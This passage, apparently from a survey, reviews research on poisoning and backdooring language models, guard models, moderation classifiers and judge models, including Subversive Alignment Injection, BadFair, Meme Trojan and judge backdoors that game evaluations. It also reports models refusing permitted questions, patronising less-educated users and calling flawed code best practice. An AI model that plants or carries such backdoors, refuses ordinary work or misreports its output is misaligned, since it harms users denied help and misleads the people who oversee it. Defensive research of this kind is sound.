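Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this danger in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the team's New York hospital system, they inserted AI-generated medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular public training set. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Models trained on the data were more likely to give harmful medical answers even when misinformation made up only 0.001% of it. The poisoning did not show in the models' scores on the usual open benchmarks.

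The effect at this dose was modest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers but does not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. It adds that the researchers used adversarial prompts. The result is worrying mainly because the dose was so small and the attack needed no trigger, so any patient who asked about an affected subject could receive the false advice.

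The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Because the checker examines the answers themselves, it can flag errors whether they came from an attacker or an unreliable website.

A later study found much larger effects with much more poisoned training data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial and open models on false advice about real, anonymised hospital notes. For each model, they trained a control on correct advice. The table shows the share of patient notes for which each version recommended a vaccine or a dangerous drug combination.

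| Model | Vaccine, correct training | Vaccine, false training | Dangerous drugs, correct training | Dangerous drugs, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% |

The controls matter most for Llama-2-70B, which recommended vaccines in only 8.0% of cases before any fine-tuning. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would therefore have made the poisoning look almost harmless. The control model, given the same amount of correct training, recommended vaccines in 86.6% of cases.

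The poisoned models also gave bad advice on a second set of patient summaries from outside their training data. Newer models were no more resistant than older ones. But the attack needed a substantial share of false examples, so it is more realistic for a malicious builder than for an outsider who can add only a few.

Yang and colleagues report that the poisoning hardly affected scores on three medical benchmarks. Most of their GPT-4o results support this, but after training on the dangerous drug advice, the model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, was 61.2%, compared with 67.7% for the control. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A hospital that tested only the poisoned model would still have no reason to find 61.2% suspicious.

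### False facts in summaries and decisions

Repeated false statements can also displace what a model has learned about subjects other than medicine. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on plausible false claims. When false versions made up at least half of the relevant material, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false. The change happened abruptly during training and carried over only partly to other languages, so a tester using another language might have missed it.

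Testers usually look for planted falsehoods by asking about them directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined how well a model's answers to such questions predict its use of the same information elsewhere. They trained eight models, with 500 million to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities, and trained matching controls on true ones. They then used the models in a guessing game. A model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four listed cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule can correct one wrong answer.

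When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but in the game the rule chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls. Direct questions therefore greatly overstated how often the falsehood itself would decide the outcome. They also did not reveal some of the damage, as Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and most of the additional errors were cities that had never appeared in the false statements about that country. Some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and together they could point to a third city.

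Models that answered a direct question correctly could still choose the false answer in a game. In a test with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

Retraining on the truth did not always repair the damage. In one set of three runs, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than random guessing. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. When Tian and Rizoiu had added the false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models scored 82.7%. The severe failure may therefore occur only when false statements replace true ones.

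They also studied real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related matters, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers tested a Qwen3.5 model with general requests about the fires, most of which did not mention arson. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text.

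Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a fact-checker who searched for it would have missed more than half. To find out what in the posts had taught the model the false story, Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately. Posts that gave the correct number, 24, but referred to arrests for arson led the model to make false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers. Posts that gave the inflated number but mentioned only charges led to no such claims.

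## Chatbots that refuse, insult or underserve a chosen group

Some backdoors make a chatbot refuse to help one group of people, insult its members or give them worse answers, whereas a slanted answer about a politician misleads anyone who asks for it. Refusals may be the easiest of these behaviours to plant, because nearly every chatbot has already learned to refuse.

### Turning a safety habit on harmless questions

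Developers teach chatbots to decline dangerous requests by training them on examples of such requests answered with a brief apology. The chatbot then declines similar requests. If someone slips harmless questions with the same kind of apology into the training examples, the chatbot learns to decline those too.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack meant to make a model refuse requests of all kinds. The refusals came with plausible reasons, so that users would not notice anything odd. The model's owner might still notice, because a chatbot that often declines ordinary requests does badly on standard tests.

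Al Mamun and colleagues avoided this problem by confining the refusals to one group. They call their attack Subversive Alignment Injection. Alignment is the training that makes a model follow its developer's standards. The poisoned data pairs harmless questions from or about the target group with refusals, and similar questions involving other groups with normal answers. This contrast teaches the model to react to the group rather than the subject of the question. Al Mamun and colleagues do not call this a backdoor because the attacker adds no separate trigger, but a mention of the group has the same effect as a trigger.

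Refusing questions about a group, such as those on men's health, can harm anyone who asks, while refusing users who mention their own profession or ethnicity harms members of that group. The team tried both, using men and the US Democratic Party as subjects, and gamers and lawyers as users. They tested four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 100 questions per group. The models refused 85% to 93% of questions involving the target group and 1% to 4% of the others.

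Making a model refuse questions on a narrower topic took less poisoned data. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, Llama-2-7B refused 73% of questions about the Democrats' health-care policy, and the newer Llama-3.1-8B refused 76%. An auditor who asked about the party's other policies could easily have missed these refusals.

The attack also worked in simulated federated training. When a tenth of the participants were malicious, the model refused an average of 59% of questions involving the target groups and less than 10% of the rest. Several detectors and data filters missed the attack, and further training on clean data weakened the refusals without removing them.

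### Why refusals may take less effort than new behaviour

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that an attacker who plants refusals can leave the model closer to its original state than one who plants new behaviour. For any question, a language model gives each possible answer a probability. Let p be the probability that the clean model refuses, and α the higher probability that the attacker wants. The smallest change that achieves this makes all refusals more likely by one common factor and all other answers less likely by another. The size of the change is

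D(α‖p) = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a clean chatbot refuses a harmless question 2% of the time and the attacker wants it to refuse 90% of the time, the divergence is about 3.2. If the attacker instead wants a kind of answer that the clean model gives once in 10,000 times, and wants it 90% of the time, the divergence is about 8.0.

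The attacker may also care which answer of a given kind the model gives. A refusal works in almost any wording, but a false story usually has to contain particular claims, and making the model favor those claims over other false stories requires a larger change to its output. Refusals therefore have two possible advantages: the clean model already produces them fairly often, and the attacker does not need a specific one.

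Al Mamun and colleagues state that either advantage alone makes refusals easier to plant, but the second is not always enough. Suppose the clean model already gives a critical answer to some question 10% of the time, as Yan and colleagues' clean chatbot did on average for abortion. Raising that to 90% requires a change of only 1.8, less than the 3.2 for refusals, unless the attacker wants very specific content. Refusals are therefore easier to plant than behaviour the model hardly ever shows, but not necessarily easier than a slant it already shows some of the time. The formula also measures how much the model's answers change, not how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

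The team's experiments have a similar limitation. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100 prompts, once with refusals as the answers and once with answers chosen because the model was unlikely to give them. The refusals required smaller changes to the weights, but this comparison provides little evidence about mildly slanted answers.

They also looked inside the model for signs of the planted refusals and found a pattern of activity that was strong for questions about the Democratic Party and weak for other topics. They interpreted this pattern as the model's new signal to refuse. But they identified it by comparing questions on different subjects, so it may partly represent the subject itself.

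Later work suggests that planted refusals share an internal feature with other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in Qwen3-8B, including one that caused refusals and one that made the model print a fixed threatening sentence. Suppressing a single feature stopped the refusals completely and the threats almost completely. This refusal backdoor was triggered by inserted words, so the result may not carry over to refusals that depend on a group.

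### A medical chatbot, nine assistants and a résumé screener

Al Mamun and colleagues then built the poisoned models into applications. The table shows the results with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Application | Model | Target group | Refused or rejected, target group | Refused or rejected, others | Parity difference as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot | Llama-7B | South Asian patients | 23% | Minimal | 23% |
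| Nine other assistants | Llama-2-7B | One ethnic group | Up to 40% | Below 10% | Up to 38% |
| Résumé screener | Llama-2-13B | Stanford graduates | 27% | 2% | 27% |

The medical chatbot was ChatDoctor, an open-source system that asks patients for their name, age, gender and ethnicity before they describe their symptoms. The team trained a poisoned adapter further on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges, as a developer who had downloaded it might. This weakened the planted refusals, but the chatbot still refused 23 of the 100 questions from South Asian patients in the matched-prompt test.

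The nine other assistants covered business, careers, creative writing, education, general questions, health, marketing, personal matters and technology. The team assumed that each assistant added the user's profile to the prompt, as many personalised services do. Without such a profile, this backdoor would affect only users who mentioned their ethnicity themselves. The 40% is the highest result. The assistants refused extra questions written by GPT-4 less often than the standard test questions.

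The résumé screener first summarised each résumé and then decided whether the candidate suited the job. The poisoning affected only the first step. When the model declined to summarise a Stanford graduate's résumé, the second step had no qualifications to assess and rejected the candidate. The team tested 100 résumés that fitted the job, then retested the same résumés with Stanford replaced by other universities.

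The favourable outcome here is selection. The screener selected 73% of the candidates from Stanford and 98% of the same candidates from elsewhere, so the demographic parity difference is

|73% − 98%| = 25 percentage points

The paper's figure of about 27% is the rejection rate for Stanford graduates, without subtracting the 2% that the screener rejected under other names. Subtracting it hardly affects the conclusion, because with 100 pairs of résumés the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 16 to 34 points. Stanford graduates are not a disadvantaged group, so the experiment is best read as showing how a refusal at one step of an automated process becomes a rejection at the next.

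All three applications used small models from 2023. The Llama-3.1-8B result on health-care policy suggests that somewhat newer models are also vulnerable, but nobody has repeated the application tests on a current commercial chatbot.

### Unequal refusals that nobody planted

Ordinary chatbots can also refuse some groups of users far more often than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of invented or anonymised users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was described as a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.6% when there was no description.

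Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to users with little education to be condescending, patronising or mocking, including some that imitated broken English, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude could have answered many of the questions it refused, since it answered them for other users. The researchers suspect that preference training had discouraged the model from answering people it might misinform.

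Comparing a suspect chatbot with those of other companies can mislead an auditor looking for a planted gap. In the same experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B refused these users no more often than anyone else, so Claude's gap would have looked suspicious, although there is no sign that anyone planted it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* likewise reports that, when users asked for harmful text about people of a particular gender, GPT-4o was the only model tested whose refusals did not differ significantly between genders. The best comparison is with a version of the same model from before the suspected tampering, which an outside auditor rarely has.

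### Insults triggered by a dialect

A backdoor can also make a chatbot demean the people it answers. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested this with African American English as the trigger. They paired prompts in that dialect with toxic answers based on ten stereotypes about Black Americans. They mixed between 4 and 200 of these poisoned examples into either about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary ones, and fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters, on the mixture.

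They then gave the models prompts in African American English (AAE) and the same prompts translated into Standard American English (SAE). Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored the answers for toxicity. In the table, higher scores mean more toxic answers.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model, AAE | 1B model, SAE | 3B model, AAE | 3B model, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
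| 4 | About 4,000 | 1.0 | Below 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | About 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | About 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Three of the four results with 200 poisoned examples fit the study's main claim. Toxicity rose sharply for African American English in both models with the smaller dataset, and in the 1B model with the larger one. It rose much less for standard English, although a score of 11.5 is still far from harmless. Poisoning had almost no effect in the fourth case, the 3B model with the larger dataset.

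The figures reported by Abbas and colleagues do not support their conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. The 3B model scored higher than the 1B model on African American English in three of the six poisoned settings and lower in the other three. Mistral-7B, the largest model they tested, never scored above 20.0. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score hardly changed until the final setting, where it reached 24.1.

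The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. With 200 poisoned examples, the additional clean data nearly tripled the 1B model's toxicity but reduced the 3B model's from 35.1 to 2.4. The 1B result resembles Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean examples can help a model learn what the trigger is. These results are reported without margins of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The classifier may also have contributed, since Ghimire found that a similar tool gave higher toxicity scores to African American English. This would matter if the models replied in the user's dialect, and it might also explain why the unpoisoned 3B model already scored 5.3 for one dialect and 0.8 for the other.

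A toxicity score can miss a politely worded stereotype, so the team also had GPT-4o audit the answers. Given a list of the ten stereotypes, GPT-4o identified which ones each answer reflected or reinforced and rated the answer's bias towards Black people from 1 to 5. For the 3B model trained on the smaller dataset with 200 poisoned examples, it found stereotypes in 72% of answers and gave an average rating of 3.6. It also found stereotypes in answers with very low toxicity scores, including those of the 1B model trained on 50 poisoned examples.

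The audit is weak evidence that the poisoning caused the stereotypes. Its published results cover only prompts in African American English, so they do not show whether speakers of standard English received fewer stereotyped answers. They also omit the unpoisoned versions of Mistral and Qwen. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 36% of Mistral's answers whether the training data contained four poisoned examples or 200, alongside about 4,000 others. A judge given a list of stereotypes to look for may find them in a third of answers whatever the training data. An audit would be much more informative if it covered both dialects, included clean models and hid from the judge which model wrote each answer.

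The clean Llama models refused requests for racist text, but the poisoned ones complied, often on the first attempt, and used slurs that did not appear in the poisoned examples. An ordinary safety test would probably reveal this side effect of the poisoning, whereas Al Mamun and colleagues' models passed such tests.

### Refusals that users see and bad answers that they don't

A user who is refused knows they have no answer and can rephrase the question, ask elsewhere or complain. But they don't know the chatbot would have answered someone else, and because chatbots often decline medical or legal questions, they can easily mistake the refusal for ordinary caution.

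People may not give a chatbot credit for that caution. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did, so they apparently did not see refusals as a sign of care. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

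A chatbot that often refused one group would therefore probably annoy its members. Nahar and colleagues did not test whether users would suspect discrimination. The refusals in their study cited missing or conflicting information, or gave no reason, and were unrelated to who was asking. An operator who received the complaints might blame an overcautious model and not investigate further.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate different ways of responding to requests that might be harmful. A response that seemed cooperative but was deliberately general or incomplete drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend such responses as a considerate way to handle risky requests. But a backdoor that gave one group similarly empty answers to harmless questions would be harder to notice, since users who think they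 have received help have little reason to complain.

Wrong answers can do more damage, because people may act on them. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, planted a backdoor in models that answer questions about medical images. When both the image and the question contained a trigger, the model was meant to diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in women but answer correctly for men. After two rounds of further training on clean data, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered correctly for 62.3% of the triggered skin images from women and 93.2% of those from men. Without the trigger, it answered correctly for 96.1% and 95.5%, respectively.

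A woman falsely diagnosed with melanoma would be frightened and might have an unnecessary biopsy, but she would have no reason to think that the model had treated her differently from a man. The backdoor requires someone to insert the trigger. It was also weaker on images from a different group of patients, where the average gap between women and men was at most about 12 percentage points for LLaVA and a smaller DeepSeek model.

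DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, has shown both kinds of harm, though there is no evidence that anyone planted them as a backdoor. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked the model to write software and varied whom the software was for. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning before replying that it could not help.

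DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs for other customers, but the code was less secure. It had serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no extra details, and in 27.2% when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In one case, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution had severe flaws, yet the model's response described the code as following best practice. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations with 250 responses each, so chance alone could produce a few gaps of eight points. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because CrowdStrike found significant increases for several politically sensitive terms. CrowdStrike doesn't have enough information to explain the pattern, but it raises the possibility that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese political rules and that the insecure code was an unintended side effect.

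A customer would notice the refusals at once, but might not discover the flaws until someone exploited them. But the person harmed by a refusal does not always see it. In the résumé screener, the program passed the model's refusal to its next step, and a candidate would have learned only that the application had failed.

An operator can easily count refusals. Al Mamun and colleagues searched the answers for standard phrases of apology and had GPT-4 check the results, and an operator could do the same for each group of users. Detecting worse answers requires someone who can recognise the right ones. To find the false diagnoses in Luo and Shu's experiment, a hospital would need the correct diagnosis for every image and would also have to test images that contained the trigger.

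## Moderation classifiers that judge groups unequally

A moderation classifier can fail a group in two ways. It can let through abuse aimed at the group (a false negative), which harms the people abused. It can also remove harmless posts by or about the group (a false positive), which silences the authors and keeps their posts from readers. Authors can notice that a post has been removed and appeal, but people who see abuse of their group stay up may conclude that the platform tolerates it.

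Even classifiers without a backdoor wrongly flag harmless text and miss abuse more often for some groups than for others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate-speech classifiers and compared their verdicts when only the group named in a sentence changed. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people in the original test, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of those 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. With the wording held constant, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, but gaps in missed abuse mostly persisted. An auditor who compares false positives without matching the sentences may therefore find gaps that come more from the test set than from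 the classifier.

An overall score can also hide which errors a classifier makes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared models that detect sexism in Arabic and found that some with similar scores made opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while smaller fine-tuned models tended to miss sexism that prescribes how women should behave or sounds benevolent.

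Some of this inequality comes from the people who supply the labels. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) combined people's ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan with simulations of different groups of moderators. People from different demographic groups wanted different comments removed, so the make-up of the moderator group affected which users the platform protected. A backdoor adds to any inequality a classifier already has.

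### An ordinary backdoor in a toxicity classifier

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor that had nothing to do with groups. They took 32,450 comments from a public competition, half of them toxic, and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 90% of them. They relabelled some of the toxic comments as non-toxic and gave them a trigger that human readers would hardly notice.

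With 3% of the training data poisoned, the strongest version passed 99.5% of toxic comments that contained the trigger. With only 0.3% poisoned (87 comments), a similar version still passed 97.9%. The researchers measured ordinary performance by the probability that the classifier rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. This was 95.3% for the model with 87 poisoned comments and 94.8% for the clean model, so this measure did not reveal the backdoor.

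Li and colleagues did not compare groups, but the ordinary backdoor that Xue and colleagues tested succeeded about 98% of the time whether or not a text concerned Jewish topics.

A backdoor that works equally well on posts about every group can still harm one group more than others. Someone who knows the trigger could add it only to posts that abuse one group, and the classifier would let those posts through while judging all others as before. A test that added the trigger to posts about every group would show the classifier failing equally for all of them, because the inequality would come from the attacker's choice of posts.

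### BadFair

BadFair, the attack that Xue and colleagues presented in 2024, builds the choice of group into the classifier. Write Φ(D) for the difference in accuracy between the target group and others on a set of texts D, and τ(D) for the same texts with the trigger added. Luo and Shu, whose medical-image backdoor follows the same principle, express the attacker's aim as two conditions:

- Φ(D) ≈ 0, so the classifier looks fair on ordinary texts
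- Φ(τ(D)) ≫ 0, so it treats the groups very differently when the trigger appears

An ordinary backdoor meets the first condition but not the second, because it makes the classifier equally inaccurate for everyone.

Xue and colleagues assumed that the attacker can tamper with part of a public dataset but does not know which model the victim will train on it. In their main test, RoBERTa learned to let through toxic comments on Jewish topics. The test used comments from Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind Perspective.

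At first, the trigger appeared only in training comments about the target group, all of them falsely labeled, so the model could rely on the trigger and ignore the group. RoBERTa passed 97.6% of triggered comments about Jewish topics, but also 97.4% of those about other groups. The team then added triggered comments about other groups with their correct labels, so that only the combination of trigger and group predicted the false label. The success rate fell to 24.4% for other groups, but it also fell to 79.5% for the target group. Adjusting the trigger then brought the final rates to 91.1% for the target group and 21.8% for other groups.

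Without the trigger, the backdoored classifier was 88.4% accurate and the clean one 89.3%. With the trigger, the accuracy gap between the groups was smaller than the 69-point difference in success rates, probably because accuracy also counts harmless comments, for which "non-toxic" is the right answer.

Xue and colleagues repeated the attack on two other tasks and with other models, including Llama-3-8B. Success rates in the table are percentages, and accuracy gaps are percentage points.

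| Task, target group and false label | Model | Success rate, target group | Success rate, others | Accuracy gap, no trigger | Accuracy gap, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments: Jewish topics, "non-toxic" | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 21.8 | 3.15 | 45.5 |
| Toxic comments: Jewish topics, "non-toxic" | Llama-3-8B | 95.6 | 22.0 | 2.11 | 42.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets: women, "negative" | RoBERTa | 78.4 | 27.1 | 4.02 | 49.1 |
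| Sentiment of tweets: women, "negative" | Llama-3-8B | 84.1 | 24.3 | 2.38 | 55.9 |
| News topics: Asia, "sports" | RoBERTa | 95.5 | 13.6 | 1.21 | 78.6 |
| News topics: Asia, "sports" | Llama-3-8B | 95.3 | 9.2 | 0.88 | 76.5 |

The larger model was no harder to attack, but the comparison is limited because the team trained only Llama-3's final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a label. That representation must already have captured both the trigger and the group clearly enough for the final layer to combine them. The experiment does not show what would happen if a developer fine-tuned the whole model, as many makers of guard models do.

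These results required a lot of poisoned data. At the main poisoning rate of 15%, about 27,000 of the 180,487 Jigsaw training comments would contain the trigger. At 1%, or about 1,800 comments, the backdoor still succeeded on 82.2% of texts about the target group, but its success rate on texts about other groups rose to 42.3% and the accuracy gap shrank to 22.6 points. At this lower rate, the model learned the trigger better than it learned to limit the backdoor to one group. The backdoor that required two trigger words together, described earlier, also became less precise with less poisoned data.

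All three datasets are standard benchmarks, and only one concerns moderation. Each test compared one target group with one other set of texts, so we can't tell whether the trigger would also affect a third group discussed in similar terms. The researchers used a list of names, places and events to identify news articles about Asia, and the classifier may have learned those words rather than a broader idea of Asia. The published results don't include how often the clean classifier made the same errors on triggered texts about other groups, so part of the 21.8% may be ordinary misses.

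The trigger was also secret, and somebody had to insert it. An attacker who inserts it personally gains little power from BadFair, because an ordinary backdoor lets through slightly more of the same posts. BadFair's main advantage is that it is harder to detect, because two standard detectors that caught nearly all the ordinary backdoors missed most of BadFair's. Restricting the backdoor to one group would do more harm if the trigger were something that many people write anyway.

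### Natural phrases and hateful memes

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) used such a trigger in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*. They trained seven kinds of model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned the data so that praise for a male actor made the models label a review negative. With at least 3% of the data poisoned, many of the models misclassified every positive review that contained the trigger phrase. At 5%, BERT and RoBERTa did so even when a related word replaced one of the words in the phrase. Automatically paraphrasing the reviews sometimes weakened the effect considerably. On one dataset, BERT and RoBERTa still misclassified only about 30% to 40% of the paraphrased reviews.

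Yavuz and Gursoy call this gender bias, but none of their four measures compares men with women. The models may have learned to classify praise for any performer as negative, which would not be gender bias. A fairer test would use the same reviews with the actor's gender changed. They also describe FABLE, a separate attack that uses triggers related to fairness against classifiers of abusive language.

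Moderation of images has the same weakness. A meme combines a picture with a short text, and each may be harmless alone, so detectors usually analyse both. In *Meme Trojan*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the training data of six such detectors to make them pass hateful memes. They used three datasets and tested each detector both with the meme's text typed in by hand and with software reading it from the picture, as a platform would. The table gives the range of the attack's success rates across the six detectors.

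| Source and subject of the memes | Text typed by hand | Text read by software |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: race, religion, gender, nationality and disability | 93.3% to 100% | 83.3% to 96.7% |
| Reddit: misogyny | 90.1% to 97.0% | 47.5% to 55.4% |
| Twitter: COVID-19 and the US election | 82.8% to 99.4% | 56.3% to 66.7% |

The success rates in the right-hand column are more realistic, and they are much lower for two of the datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the software's errors in reading the text. The backdoored detectors also performed poorly on Facebook memes without the trigger, choosing correctly between "hateful" and "not hateful" only 61% to 66% of the time when the text was typed in. They probably would have missed many hateful memes even without the trigger, and the success rates count any such misses as successes.

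The team tested one defence, which filters suspicious features out of the model's internal activity, on a single detector. It cut the attack's success rate to 26.7% for the Reddit memes but left it at 100% for the Facebook ones. Accuracy on ordinary Facebook memes fell to 50.9%, about chance level.

Wang and colleagues did not report results by group, so their Facebook results don't show whether memes attacking one religion, for example, passed more often than memes attacking another. The hateful Reddit memes were all misogynistic, so a backdoor in the Reddit detector could only let through abuse of women, even though the backdoor itself did not target women.

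### Guard models

When a guard model flags a harmless request, the user gets a refusal, even if the chatbot would have answered. Guard models need frequent updates because people keep finding new ways to get harmful requests past them. One approach, which Anthropic has adopted, is to collect examples of each new method, have a language model write variants of them, and fine-tune the guard on the result.

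In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated such an update on Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta. An attacker who submitted 18 tampered examples could get harmless questions labeled "unsafe" into the new training data. Each example led to three variants on average, so 18 were enough to poison about 1% of the data.

On average, the poisoned guards flagged 77.8% of harmless questions on the subject the attacker had chosen and 4.7% of those on other subjects. The clean guard flagged almost none. The rate on the chosen subject was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high-school biology. In another test, the poisoned guard flagged at least 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT and at most 19% of those that mentioned its competitor Claude.

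The team did not try the name of a religion or an ethnic group, so the experiment is not direct evidence of bias against people. It still resembles everyday discrimination more than BadFair does in one respect, because ordinary users set off the false verdict just by mentioning the subject. A person who asked a legal question would get a refusal even if nobody had inserted a secret phrase. An audit comparing harmless requests by subject would also find this problem quickly, but it would miss BadFair.

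The attack depended on which model wrote the variants. When the researchers replaced it with one trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input, the share of law questions flagged fell from 98% to 0%. They expect stronger attacks could overcome this protection, but did not demonstrate it. They also showed that poisoned updates can make a guard miss harmful requests.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, planted a backdoor in a much smaller guard, based on a Llama model with about one billion parameters. They poisoned 10% of its training data to make it label unsafe prompts safe when a trigger appeared. The share of triggered prompts labelled safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%.

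The starting figure of 45.0% makes this result hard to read. A guard that is right 92.7% of the time would not normally pass nearly half of all unsafe prompts. Either the trigger itself confused the clean guard or the test included harmless prompts, which deserve to pass. Of the prompts that the clean guard flagged, the backdoor let through roughly

(82.9 − 45.0) ÷ (100 − 45.0) ≈ 69%

if it did not cause any new flags. This is a better estimate of the backdoor's own effect than either 82.9% or the rise of 38 points.

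Larger models can learn such backdoors too. *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, includes safety classifiers that label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger appears. One trigger is a writing style typical of young people, which would make a classifier's verdict depend on the writer's likely age. However, *ToxScreen* tests whether defenders can find triggers and does not compare error rates between groups.

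### Models used as judges

Tong and colleagues mainly studied judge models. In their scenario, a company wants its chatbot to do well in an evaluation, so it trains the chatbot to include a trigger in every answer and poisons the judge to reward the trigger. When the attacker fully controlled the judge's training data and poisoned 10% of it, the chatbot's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini, an independent judge, gave the same chatbot about 1.6. A backdoor could also lower a competitor's scores if the competitor's chatbot produced the trigger. In one version, the judge gave the competitor the lowest score every time, up from 68.8% of the time before the poisoning.

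The attack was much weaker when the attacker could add the trigger to training texts but not choose their scores. The average score then rose from 1.3 to 2.3 when the trigger was a rare word, and did not rise with two less conspicuous triggers. Someone who only published poisoned text on the web would therefore have had little influence on this judge.

The study examined unequal treatment of companies and did not test judgments about social groups. But many of the bias measurements in earlier sections relied on a judge model. If a backdoored judge scored slanted answers about one group as neutral, an audit would understate the gap between groups, and checking the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers would not reveal the cause. Human labels for a sample of answers about each group would help, but only if the sample contained the backdoor's trigger.

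### How a biased label spreads

A classifier that moderates posts on a platform may also select training text for a future chatbot and screen what that chatbot writes. Its errors then affect people who never used the platform.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guard models, with no attack involved. The test sentences came from Common Crawl and mentioned a gender or a place of origin. The table covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for web text in general.

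| System | Use | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual vocabulary | Filtering training data | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Screening a chatbot | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Screening a chatbot | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Screening a chatbot | 43.6% | 68.3% |

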